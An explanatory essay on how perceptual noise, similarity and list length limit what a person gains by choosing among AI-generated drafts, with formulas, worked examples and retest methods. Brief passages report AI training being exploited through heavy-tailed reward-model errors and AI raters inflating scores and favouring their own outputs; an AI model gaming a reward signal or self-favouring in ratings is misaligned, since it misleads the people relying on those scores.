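# How noise and limits on comparison reduce what people achieve by choosing among options

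## What a person contributes by choosing among AI proposals

Many AI systems produce several versions of something and leave a person to pick one. For example, an assistant might draft sixteen versions of a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the tenant reads them and sends the one she likes best. Image generators and music tools often work this way too, and *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) describes design software in which the AI generates variations and the designer compares them and decides which go forward. How much the person's choice improves the result depends on how well they judge, how different the options are and how many there are.

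The AI searches the enormous number of letters it could write and produces sixteen drafts, and the tenant selects one to send to her landlord. If the AI writes well, she can send a good letter even by picking at random, but her picking then contributes nothing to it. Her contribution as selector (the person who picks one of the options shown) is whatever her choice adds beyond a random pick from the same sixteen drafts.

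She also wrote the request, which may matter more than her choice. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on collaborative coding in which replacing the human selector with an AI did not worsen the results, as long as a human still wrote the instructions. Since the AI raters inflated scores and preferred their own outputs, the human selectors they replaced can't have been adding much. This is one experiment, on code, but it is a reason not to assume that a person directs the result by choosing among proposals.

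### What counts as a good choice

Here, an option's quality is how good it is by the standard the selector would apply with full information and no error. If the tenant wants a stiff letter, a stiff letter has high quality, whatever a lawyer would think. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the standard has to be the selector's own. A teacher asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent finds a correct price but assumes that all the children live in the state, and some don't. The answer satisfies the task as she stated it but is wrong for her, and a more capable agent could make the same assumption.

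The selector judges each letter by her impression of its quality, and perceptual noise is the random error in that impression. For example, she skims one letter, reads another just after a bad one, and might rate both differently tomorrow.

There are two common ways to score her choice. The hit rate is the probability that she picks the single best option in the set. The selection gain is the expected quality of the option she picks minus the expected quality of one drawn at random. As the number of options, k, increases, the hit rate can fall while the selection gain rises.

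For example, suppose each draft's quality is a random number between 0 and 100, so that a blind pick scores 50 on average. The selector can always recognise the top quarter of the drafts but can't rank the drafts within it. With four drafts, the top quarter is a single draft, so her hit rate is 100% and the expected quality of her pick is 80, a gain of 30. With sixteen drafts, the top quarter is four drafts, and she picks among them at random. Her hit rate drops to 25%, but the expected quality of her pick rises to about 85, a gain of 35. She misses the best draft more often because she can't tell it from three others, although those three are still better on average than the best draft in a set of four.

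The same difficulty arises in interpreting real experiments. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to pick the best drone from sets of two, eight and sixteen AI-generated designs. A simulator supplied each drone's performance, and a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, two measures of lift, and cost determined which drone was best. The paper plots how often participants found the best drone without listing the figures, but the counts can be worked out from its test statistics. When the 29 drone hobbyists among the participants saw performance figures and no pictures, 27 found the best of two drones, 13 the best of eight and 10 the best of sixteen.

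The hobbyists' hit rate fell from 93% to 34%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that having more options overwhelms people. The drop doesn't establish this, because the hit rate from random picking would also have fallen, from 50% to about 6%. The hobbyists therefore went from a little under twice the chance rate to more than five times it. Each set size also came with a different design problem, so the sixteen-drone problem may have been harder. It would be more useful to know how the quality of the chosen drones changed, which a hit rate doesn't measure.

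The drone experiment also showed an error that comes from bias rather than noise. When participants saw only pictures of the two drones, just 4 of the 29 hobbyists and 13 of the 127 engineering students picked the better one. Choosing at random would have got about half right. Random error can lower a selector's accuracy towards chance but not far below it, so a result like this requires a bias that most of the participants share. Xu and colleagues did find that people strongly preferred conventional, symmetrical drones when they had only pictures to go on. In such a case the selection gain is negative, which means a random pick would have done better.

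Whether to care about hit rate or selection gain depends on the task. For a letter, the second-best draft is usually fine, and gain is the sensible measure. A medical diagnosis is different, since there the second-best label may be simply wrong. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, start from that case. In their model an algorithm narrows n items down to k, a doctor picks one of the k, and success means ending up with the best of all n. (This is stricter than the hit rate defined above, because the algorithm can lose the best item before the doctor sees anything.)

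Donahue and colleagues prove that when a person chooses between two items shown by an algorithm, and the person and algorithm are equally accurate and err independently, the pair finds the best item more often than either would alone. When their accuracy differs, the person's matters more, which the researchers show for the case where the algorithm selects two of three items. This is because once the algorithm nearly always includes the best item, making it more accurate helps very little, while any improvement in the person's judgment directly improves the final choice.

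They also find that letting the person choose brings no improvement when the algorithm is clearly more accurate than she is. If she takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds her own errors to it, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone.

A person can get a good outcome without controlling it. Control is how much the outcome would change if the selector's preferences were different. We can test whether the tenant has any by giving the same sixteen letters to a second tenant, who wants to stay on friendly terms with the landlord. If he picks a softer letter than she does, their preferences are affecting the outcome. If all sixteen drafts are stiff, he has little control, however carefully he reads. If both tenants read so carelessly that their picks are close to random, they will probably send different letters, but not because their preferences differ. A better assistant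 can improve every draft without changing how much control the tenants have.

### A model of an error-prone selector

The standard way to put this into mathematics is the random utility model, and it takes one line:

perceived quality = quality + error

*Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) sets out a version in which every option has a fixed true value, each value has a separate random error added to it, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Suppose letter A has quality 70 and letter B has 65. If the errors one morning are −4 and +3, the letters look like 66 and 68, and the tenant sends B, though on most mornings she would send A. With sixteen letters, each with its own error, her choice depends partly on quality and partly on luck.

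The idea is almost a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people give different answers about the same pair of items on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates, and he used the size of the fluctuation as a unit of measurement. In the simplest version of his law, which he called Case V, every item's impression varies by the same amount σ (its standard deviation) and the errors are independent. Then

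quality of A − quality of B = 1.41 × σ × x

where x is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of occasions on which A wins. If the tenant prefers A to B 84 times out of 100, x is 1, and A is better by 1.41 times her noise. If she splits 50–50, x is 0 and the model puts the two letters level. Thurstone had in mind not only weights and shades of grey but also the excellence of handwriting and school compositions, which is close to the problem of the sixteen letters.

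His full law also allows the errors to be correlated. A reader in a generous mood overrates both specimens, and much of that error cancels when she compares them. Contrast instead adds to the error in the comparison, because a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it is.

The Bradley-Terry model does the same job with a simpler formula. It gives each option a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the 1920s, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and researchers now use it in developing large language models. Both models are random utility models, but Thurstone's has normally distributed errors, while Bradley-Terry follows from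 errors with a Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly different bell-like shape. The choice between them rarely matters in practice, since Bradley (1982) reports in *Paired Comparisons* that they give very similar results.

Both models describe choices between two things. The extension to larger sets comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under his choice axiom, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, the probability of choosing an option equals its strength divided by the total strength of all the options in the set. If one letter is twice as strong as each of fifteen equal rivals, it wins two thirds of its pairwise comparisons, but the tenant picks it from the full set of sixteen only 2 times in 17, or 12% of the time, even though her judgment of any given pair is no worse.

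Economists adopted the model but changed the meaning of its error term, which can mislead anyone who borrows their methods. Daniel McFadden, in an account for Access Magazine, describes building travel forecasts on the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. In 1973 the official forecast was that the San Francisco area's new rail system would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Much of the randomness in such forecasts comes from differences in taste, such as some people's liking for trains. A planner who wants to predict total ridership has little need to know whether a surprising choice reflects an unusual taste or a mistake. The distinction is crucial when a person selects among AI proposals, because the person is there to supply taste and noise interferes with that. Two tenants who choose different letters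 may each have picked the one that best suits their own taste, but if a tenant reverses her choice the next day when nothing else has changed, that is evidence of noise.

### Two claims about adding options

One view is that more options give a person more say. A person with one draft can only accept or reject it. Each further draft might be one she prefers, and she can ignore it if it isn't. She also knows things the AI doesn't, such as that the landlord is her cousin, but she can use that knowledge to choose only if the drafts differ in ways it helps her judge. Even with noise, her expected gain rises with every draft, though by less each time, as long as she judges the sixteenth as well as the second and all the drafts come from the same source. One group of novice musicians in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) acted on this view by running a music generator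 about fifty times and keeping the best melody.

The opposing view is that beyond some number a person can't tell the options apart, and extra ones only add noise. The best argument for this view is that the condition in the last paragraph fails. People read the sixteenth letter less carefully than the second. Sixteen drafts from one model and one request may also differ by less than the reader's own error, so that the reader chooses by chance or takes whichever came first. Another participant in the same music study said that at first "every idea was like a good idea", and a person who judges this way gets no selection gain. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that overloaded evaluators may also fall back on shortcuts that count against unfamiliar ideas, in which case a longer list biases the choice toward familiar ones. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) accordingly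 advises designers to avoid offering too many options, but also to prefer diverse ones. The most extreme concern is choice overload, in which adding options leads people to choose worse, feel less satisfied or not choose at all.

The disagreement is mostly about how the selector's noise changes as k grows. The first view is right if the noise stays constant, and the second is right if it grows fast enough. The value of k at which the second view begins to hold will differ between tasks and between people.

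Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 48 people with some statistical training either one AI-generated data analysis or several, and measured how much the results shifted their estimates. People who saw several analyses relied less on extreme results, but going from three analyses to nine brought little further benefit. The researchers had deliberately made the single analysis an extreme one, which biases the comparison in favour of showing several, and participants were revising a belief rather than choosing among the analyses. The study supports showing more than one option, but gives much weaker support for showing as many as nine.

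Someone setting up a selection step meets the obstacles in roughly this order. Noise is present from the start, because a selector will sometimes pick the worse of just two letters. Similarity comes next, because even a perfect judge would gain little by choosing between nearly identical drafts. As the list gets longer, some options go unexamined, and a brilliant letter adds nothing if nobody reads it. The selector's preferences may also form a cycle, in which she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so there is no best letter for her to find. Fatigue usually comes last, after a long run of choices has begun to weaken her judgment.

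## Calculating the gain from picking the best of several options

A selector's errors cost her part of the gain she could have made, and for normally distributed errors a short formula gives the size of the loss. The formula also assumes that the quality of the drafts follows a normal distribution and that the tenant judges the last draft as accurately as the first. (Her noise may in fact rise with k, which takes a separate measurement to find out.)

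### Deriving the formula

Let σ be the standard deviation of quality across the drafts the AI might write, and let τ be the standard deviation of the tenant's errors. (In Thurstone's law σ stood for the noise. From here on it stands for the spread of quality.) If her errors are unrelated to quality, the two variances add up, so the drafts she perceives have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²). Reliability is the share of that perceived variance which comes from actual quality:

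a² = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Its square root, a, is her selection accuracy, the correlation between perceived and actual quality.

The tenant picks the draft that looks best to her. The highest of k draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, m(k) standard deviations above the mean, so her pick looks better than an average draft by m(k) × √(σ² + τ²). Part of this lead is luck, because a draft can come out on top by being good or by catching her in a generous moment. When quality and noise are both normal, a draft that looks x points better than average is really better by a² × x points on average. Her expected gain is therefore a² × √(σ² + τ²) × m(k), and since √(σ² + τ²) is the same as σ/a, this simplifies to

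selection gain = a × σ × m(k)

Suppose the drafts of the letter average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the tenant's reliability is 0.54, which one can estimate by having her judge the same drafts twice. Her accuracy is then 0.73, and her errors have a standard deviation of about 9 points, almost as large as the real differences between drafts. With sixteen drafts she gains 0.73 × 10 × 1.77, or about 13 points. A selector who made no errors would gain 17.7 points.

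| Options shown (k) | m(k): error-free gain, in units of σ | Gain at a = 0.73, in units of σ | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | between 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.75 | between 2 and 3 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.04 | just over 4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.29 | between 6 and 7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.83 | between 18 and 19 |

The last column gives the number of drafts from which an error-free selector would gain as much. At k = 16 the tenant gains 1.29σ. An error-free selector gains 1.27σ from six drafts and 1.35σ from seven, so the tenant's noise cancels the benefit of nine or ten of her sixteen drafts. To match an error-free selector who reads sixteen drafts, she would have to read between 75 and 80 and judge them all as accurately as the first.

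For other values of k, the exact m(k) is the integral of k × x × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) over all x, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. In a spreadsheet it is easier to use the approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

m(k) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴

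They give it for every k from 2 to 100 million, and it reproduces the values in the table to within 0.01.

The three factors in the formula multiply, so a 10% increase in either accuracy or the spread of quality raises the gain by 10%, whatever the number of drafts. Increasing the number of drafts, k, has much less effect. Going from two drafts to four brings the tenant another 3.4 points, but going from sixteen to thirty-two brings her only 2.2, and she has to read sixteen more letters. If she instead judged the original sixteen a little more accurately, raising a from 0.73 to 0.80, her gain would rise by 1.2 points, about half as much.

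### The same formula in breeding and hiring

Animal breeders have used this calculation for decades. A breeder who wants cows that give more milk picks the best milkers as parents, but a cow's yield also depends on feed, age and weather, which her calves don't inherit. *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter from Iowa State University, gives the rule as R = b × S. R is how far the offspring exceed the herd average, S (the selection differential) is how far their chosen parents exceed it, and b is the slope of the line that predicts offspring from the average of their two parents. Breeders usually take b to equal the heritability, h², which is the share of variation in the trait due to additive genetic effects. If the herd averages 30 litres a day, the chosen parents average 36 and the heritability is 0.3, the breeder can expect the daughters to average 31.8 litres.

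Heritability corresponds to the selector's reliability. Breeders also write S as the intensity of selection multiplied by the standard deviation of the trait, so the response is intensity × h × (standard deviation of the inherited part), which matches m(k) × a × σ term by term. The two cases differ in that the part of a cow's yield that she can't pass on is still milk, whereas noise changes only how good a letter appears to be.

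Employers face the same problem when they use a test to decide whom to hire. The correlation between test scores and later job performance, which psychologists call the test's validity, corresponds to a. In the 1940s the American psychologist Hubert Brogden showed that a test with a validity of 0.5 brings an employer half the gain of a perfect one. Psychologists had often judged tests by the square of the validity, which made such a test look 25% effective. The tenant likewise loses only 27% of the possible gain, although a reliability of 0.54 might suggest that she loses nearly half.

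In 1949 Brogden also included the cost of testing in the calculation, and in the following decade Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser developed the approach into a general theory of personnel decisions. For the tenant, the equivalent is the time she spends reading drafts. A seventeenth draft would add 0.2 points to her expected gain, which may not be worth the time needed to read another page.

### A rough rule for the effective number

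For very large k, m(k) grows like √(2 ln k), and this gives a shortcut. If n is the effective number of options, then by definition an error-free selector gains as much from n options as the noisy selector gains from k:

√(2 ln n) = a × √(2 ln k)

Squaring both sides gives ln n = a² × ln k, and so

n ≈ k^(a²)

Under this rule, the effective number of options is roughly the square root of the number shown when reliability is 0.5, and roughly the fourth root when it is 0.25. At the tenant's reliability, doubling the number of drafts multiplies the effective number by about 1.45.

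The k^(a²) rule is too pessimistic for planning, however. For 16 drafts it gives an effective number of 4.5, when the exact answer is between 6 and 7, and for 100 drafts it gives 12, when the exact answer is between 18 and 19. The error comes from using √(2 ln k) to approximate m(k). *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) shows that this approximation gives 2.80 at k = 50, where the true value is 2.25, and 5.26 at a million, where the true value is 4.86. The paper recommends dropping the approximation unless k is "fantastically large". Even at a million drafts, the rule would give the tenant an effective number of about 1,700, when the correct figure is around 3,000. The rule is fine for showing how the effective number depends on reliability, but calculating the number accurately requires looking up m(k).

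### Constant noise sets no ceiling

Under the formula, the gain keeps growing with k, because noise multiplies it by the same factor at every k and m(k) has no upper limit. But m(k) rises very slowly. According to DasGupta and colleagues, it is 3.85 for ten thousand options, 4.86 for a million and 6.09 for a billion. If a tenant with an accuracy of 0.73 could read a million letters without tiring, she would gain 3.5σ.

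This matters for the dispute about whether extra options only add noise. If the noise is normally distributed, unrelated to quality and no larger for a long list, people's inability to judge options accurately is a reason to expect less from each added option and to weigh that gain against the effort of reading, but it is not by itself a reason to show fewer. Anyone who claims that more options do harm, or stop helping altogether, has to show that one of these assumptions fails.

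One departure from the assumptions turns out to change less than one might expect. Selectors sometimes lapse, which means that they pick without regard to quality, for instance by clicking the wrong letter or taking whichever is on top because the phone is ringing. If this happens in a fixed share of choices, those choices gain nothing on average and the rest gain as before:

selection gain = (1 − lapse rate) × a × σ × m(k)

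With a lapse rate of 10%, the tenant's gain from sixteen drafts falls from 12.9 points to 11.6, and her effective number drops from between six and seven to five. With a hundred drafts, her effective number drops from between 18 and 19 to between 12 and 13. Lapses reduce the gain by a further 10% without putting a ceiling on it. They do put a ceiling on the hit rate, because a person who picks blindly one time in ten will rarely find the best of a hundred drafts on those occasions, however well she chooses on the others.

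### Bounded quality

There is a limit to how good a real letter can be. Once several drafts of a letter about a boiler say everything they should, there is nothing left to gain.

The earlier example with scores from 0 to 100 had such a limit, because no selector could gain more than 50 points over a blind pick. An error-free selector would expect a score of 80 from four drafts, 94 from sixteen and 99 from a hundred, so the first sixteen drafts provide about 44 of the possible 50 points. A selector who lapses 10% of the time can never expect a score above 95. The tenant in that example had a lower limit, because she could recognise the top quarter of drafts but couldn't rank them. However many she read, her expected score couldn't exceed 87.5, the average for that quarter.

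The gain also has a ceiling when the selector wants a particular amount of something and misjudges how much of it an option has. Suppose the tenant wants a letter of a certain firmness. With enough drafts, she can find one that seems exactly right, but its true firmness will still be off by her error in judging it, and more drafts won't reduce that error.

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) calculates this gain for dating. Each person is a point in a space of personality traits, and a good match is someone nearby in that space. A user can meet a few people and judge them accurately, or let a platform compare an AI imitation of her with imitations of any number of candidates. Each imitation is slightly wrong. Liang proves that there is always some finite number of meetings that gives a better match than the platform, even if the platform has infinitely many candidates.

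With a single trait, if the candidates are spread evenly and the farthest is at a distance of 1, the best of m people met in person is at an average distance of 1/(m + 1). If the platform's error in comparing two people has a standard deviation of 0.2, the candidate who seems to be a perfect match is actually at an average distance of 0.16, and enlarging the pool does not reduce this distance. If the user meets six people, the best of them is at an average distance of 0.14.

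Liang's more striking result is that when personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people is better than searching an infinite platform. The advantage is very small, however, because in a space with very many dimensions nearly all candidates are about equally far away, so even choosing the better of two is almost the same as picking one person at random. For someone designing a selection step, the one-trait case is more useful because it shows that a fairly small error firmly limits what a longer list can achieve.

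### Errors with heavy tails

In all these cases, each additional option adds less to the gain but doesn't reduce it. If the selector's noise stays the same, the gain can fall as k rises only if her largest errors are big enough to make worse options look better than the best ones.

Normally distributed errors become rarer very quickly as they get larger. Of those above four standard deviations, fewer than 1 in 100 are above five. When a draft looks extraordinarily good to a selector with normal errors, the most likely explanation is that the draft is good and she has somewhat overrated it. Some distributions have heavier tails, so an enormous error is not much rarer than a large one. A draft that looks extraordinary is then more likely to be an ordinary draft that she has badly overrated.

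Suppose the tenant judges perfectly, except that 1 draft in 100 strikes her as superb for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as an opening line she happens to love. These illusions vary so widely in strength that quality doesn't affect which she prefers if she meets two of them. Whenever the list includes such a draft, she picks it and on average gains nothing. Otherwise she picks the best draft. Her average gain is therefore 0.99^k × m(k) × σ. It reaches 1.50σ with sixteen drafts and peaks at 1.53σ with about twenty-three. It falls to 0.92σ with a hundred drafts and 0.02σ with five hundred, which is hardly better than picking at random.

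Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this effect in AI training in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Developers train a reward model to predict human ratings and then train the AI to score well on it, so errors in the reward model act like a selector's noise. Training harder on the reward can produce unlimited real improvement if these errors have light tails, but if they have heavy tails, the AI can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before.

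The mathematics also covers the simpler case of picking options that look good. Let perceived quality be quality plus an error that is independent of it, and consider only the options whose perceived quality exceeds some threshold t. As t rises, the average quality of these options falls back to the average of all options under the following conditions:

- Quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having heavy tails. When the sum of two such errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous by itself. Log-normal and power-law errors qualify.
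- The tail of quality is thinner than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Precisely, for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(quality > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero.

Picking the option that looks best out of k is the same as using a mixture of such thresholds. These thresholds rise as k grows, so the selection gain also goes to zero.

Conversely, if the error's tail thins out faster than an exponential, as the tail of a normal or bounded error does, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the options above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If quality has a much heavier tail than the error, the selector's noise also matters less and less as the list grows. That could be true of research ideas, if a few of them are worth thousands of times more than the rest, but probably not of letters to a landlord.

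Someone who plans to show a person eight or sixteen options probably doesn't need to worry much about this. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and in the example above the tenant still did well with sixteen drafts because her illusions were rare. She would do badly if they affected 1 draft in 10. Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. That is reassuring about those models, but a human reader's worst mistakes may follow a different pattern.

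The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. Picking the best-looking option is never worse on average than picking at random if this assumption holds, but it can be worse if it fails, as it was for the people who judged two drones by their pictures. An AI that writes fluently may also write bad letters whose flaws are especially hard to spot, so that the drafts readers overrate most are among the worst.

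### Why the chosen option disappoints

Even when everything goes well, the selector will usually think her pick is better than it is. In the running example, the best-looking of sixteen drafts looks like a 74 to the tenant, but drafts that win this way are worth 63 on average. Her errors average out to zero over all sixteen drafts, but her error on the winner tends to be positive because overrating a draft helps it win.

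*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about analysts who rank investments by estimated value, gave the effect its name. The effect is largest when the options are equally good and only the errors differ. For that case, an AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and about 2 for thirty, which are the values of m(3) and m(30).

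Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they published a correction replacing figures from a faulty simulation. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the 0.22 originally reported. It falls to 0.07 only when the spacing is three standard deviations, at which point the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.

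So a person can make the right choice and still overrate it. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate rather than a bad decision. In 2007, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied a version of the problem in which someone makes many separate choices between two options and then estimates the value of the whole series. The optimism doesn't cancel out, because every choice adds some. If a thousand tenants each picked the better-looking of two letters, with the same noise as in the running example, they would overrate the letters they sent by about 3.5 points on average.

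Evaluating a selection step by asking selectors how good their chosen options are can therefore be misleading. If the sixteen drafts were all equally good, a tenant with errors of 9 points would still rate her favourite about 16 points above the average draft, even though her real gain would be zero. The apparent gain would also rise with every draft added, which would look like strong evidence for showing more of them.

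Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each impression as uncertain and combine it with what one knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. With normal quality and noise, this means pulling each rating towards the average by a factor equal to the reliability:

corrected estimate = average + a² × (perceived quality − average)

For the tenant's favourite this gives 50 + 0.54 × (74 − 50), or 63, which is correct on average. When she is equally uncertain about all the drafts, the correction moves every rating towards 50 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. She picks the same letter but expects less of it.

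When some options are more uncertain than others, the correction can change which one looks best. Suppose the tenant reads one letter carefully, with a reliability of 0.8, and rates it 65. She skims another, with a reliability of 0.3, and rates it 72. The corrected estimates are 62 and 57, so she should send the letter she read carefully. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made up a similar test with boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and had an exact label. Nine others held 45 coins each, and their labels could be wrong by up to 19 coins either way. The highest of those labels read 60, so someone who chose the box with the highest label would get 45 coins instead of 50.

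The correction requires an average and a reliability, and guessing these badly will replace one wrong estimate with another. The correction also can't remove an error that affects every draft in the same direction, such as one caused by a cheerful mood. Measuring the winner again avoids the need to guess.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose between versions of the software that surrounds an AI agent. They prove that if the errors in the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the highest measured score among K versions exceeds that version's true score by at most s × √(2 ln K) on average. With ten to thirty versions and one test run each, this bound is 0.05 or 0.06 on their scale, more than the 0.035 they require to count a difference as real. They therefore average four runs, which halves the bound,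 and retest each accepted version before comparing other versions with it.

The tenant can do something similar by putting her chosen letter away and rating it again the next morning. If she has forgotten her first rating, the error in her second did not affect her choice, so the second rating will be close to 63 on average.

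## Measuring how consistent the selector is

The formula for selection gain needs a value for the selector's accuracy, but nobody can look up how good a letter is by the tenant's own standard. We can instead give her the same choice twice, because the noisier her judgment, the more often she will change her mind.

### Running a retest

In the simplest retest, the tenant picks the better letter in each of a few dozen pairs, then judges the same pairs again some days later, in a new order and without seeing her earlier answers. The delay should be long enough for her to forget those answers but short enough that she still wants the same thing. If the landlord fixes the boiler in the meantime, her answers may change because she wants something different from the letter, and that change isn't noise.

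In half of the pairs, the two letters should switch sides the second time. Otherwise someone who always takes the left-hand letter would look perfectly consistent. With the switch, she contradicts herself on every switched pair, and comparing her consistency on switched and unswitched pairs shows how much position affects her choices.

A few pairs should consist of the same letter twice, to show what she does when there is no difference to judge. If she has to pick one, her picks should split about evenly between left and right. If she may also answer "about the same", these pairs show how readily she reports a preference between identical letters.

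Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend retesting people who rate AI outputs for training by repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in a separate session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. On a job of 10,000 ratings that costs $5,000, repeating 5% adds $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable estimate, which is optimistic. If someone's true rate of agreement is 68%, a rate measured from 20 repeats will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a person who almost never changes her mind from one who answers at random, but not to calculate a selection gain.

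The retest should also use the same format as the real choice. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students compared pairs of AI responses and, at another time, scored each response separately from 1 to 5. A student's stated preference matched the one implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. In most of the mismatches, one of the two methods produced a tie, but for 12% of pairs the methods favoured opposite responses.

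Comparing options is sometimes more reliable than scoring them, but not always. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that experts on Chinese painting agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found hardly any difference for AI responses.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest on language model outputs. Its 87 participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model had written both answers, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without. Participants gave their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

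Ten of the judges came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

The researchers concluded that the "slightly better" judgments were too inconsistent to use and tested their models only on the stronger ones. People plausibly reverse weak preferences more often, but with so few comparisons this gap could be due to chance. The overall result, 51 out of 75, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the comparisons came from only ten people.

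### From agreement to accuracy

Test-retest agreement and accuracy can be converted into each other. Suppose the tenant compares the same two letters on two occasions. She perceives the true difference in quality plus a new error each time. If quality and errors are normally distributed as before, quality contributes a variance of 2σ² to each perceived difference and the errors contribute 2τ². Only the part from quality is common to both occasions, so the correlation between the two perceived differences is 2σ² / (2σ² + 2τ²), which is her reliability, a².

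She picks the same letter twice when both perceived differences have the same sign. To see how often this happens, imagine a dart that lands at random around the centre of a board, with the same spread in every direction. Draw two lines through the centre and measure how far along each line the dart has landed. These two measurements are normally distributed, and if the angle between the lines is θ, their correlation is cos θ. They have opposite signs only when the dart lands in one of two wedges, each with an angle of θ, which together make up a share θ/π of the board. The measurements therefore have the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. Setting cos θ equal to a² gives

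agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(a²)/π

and, in the other direction,

a² = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2))

with angles in radians. An agreement of 68% gives a reliability of 0.54, the value used for the tenant above. The correlation between the perceived difference and the actual one is a, so by the same argument she picks the better of two letters with probability 1/2 + arcsin(a)/π, or 76% of the time. This is higher than 68% because a change of mind means that only one of her two choices was wrong.

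| Agreement with herself | Reliability (a²) | Accuracy (a) | Picks the better of two | Gain from sixteen drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.56 | 69% | 9.8 points |
| 68% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 76% | 12.9 points |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 86% | 15.9 points |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 93% | 17.2 points |

Without assuming normal distributions, an agreement of 68% is compatible with any share of correct choices from 68% to 80%, as long as she is at least as likely to choose the better letter as the worse one in every pair. The share is 68% if she always chooses correctly on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. It is 80% if she has the same 80% chance of being right on every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

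Occasional inattention would also give the highest value. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the people who compare AI responses by their self-consistency, because there is no true answer to check them against. In its model, a person either considers a pair carefully or flips a coin. If careful answers never change, someone who gives the same answer to a repeated pair 68% of the time is careful 60% of the time and picks the response they would carefully choose 80% of the time.

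The conversion assumes no ties. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included only pairs where participants had first picked a side, but they could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. If they had been forced to choose, about half of those ties would have gone to the original side, so 68% is too low by this measure. If all 24 changes were ties, the corrected figure would be 84%. But leaving out the pairs that participants had first called equal, which were probably among the hardest, raises the agreement.

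It also assumes that the participants had forgotten their earlier answers. If they remembered 20% of them and repeated these to be consistent, they would need to agree with themselves on only 60% of the other pairs to reach 68% overall, and their true reliability would be 0.31 instead of 0.54. The small sample matters just as much, because the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 57% to 79%. That range puts the reliability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and the tenant's gain from sixteen drafts between about 8 and 16 points. So 0.54 is a reasonable starting value, but anyone setting up a selection step should run their own retest.

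### Agreement between people

Researchers report agreement between two people far more often than one person's agreement with herself. Agreement between two people is harder to interpret, because two careful people may want different things.

How ties are counted makes a large difference to measured agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev had two students judge each of 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. The students could answer A, B or no preference, and they gave the same answer for 59% of the pairs. If "no preference" counts as a match with any answer, agreement rises to 81%, so the students picked opposite responses for the other 19%. This implies that when both took a side, they agreed between 67% and 76% of the time.

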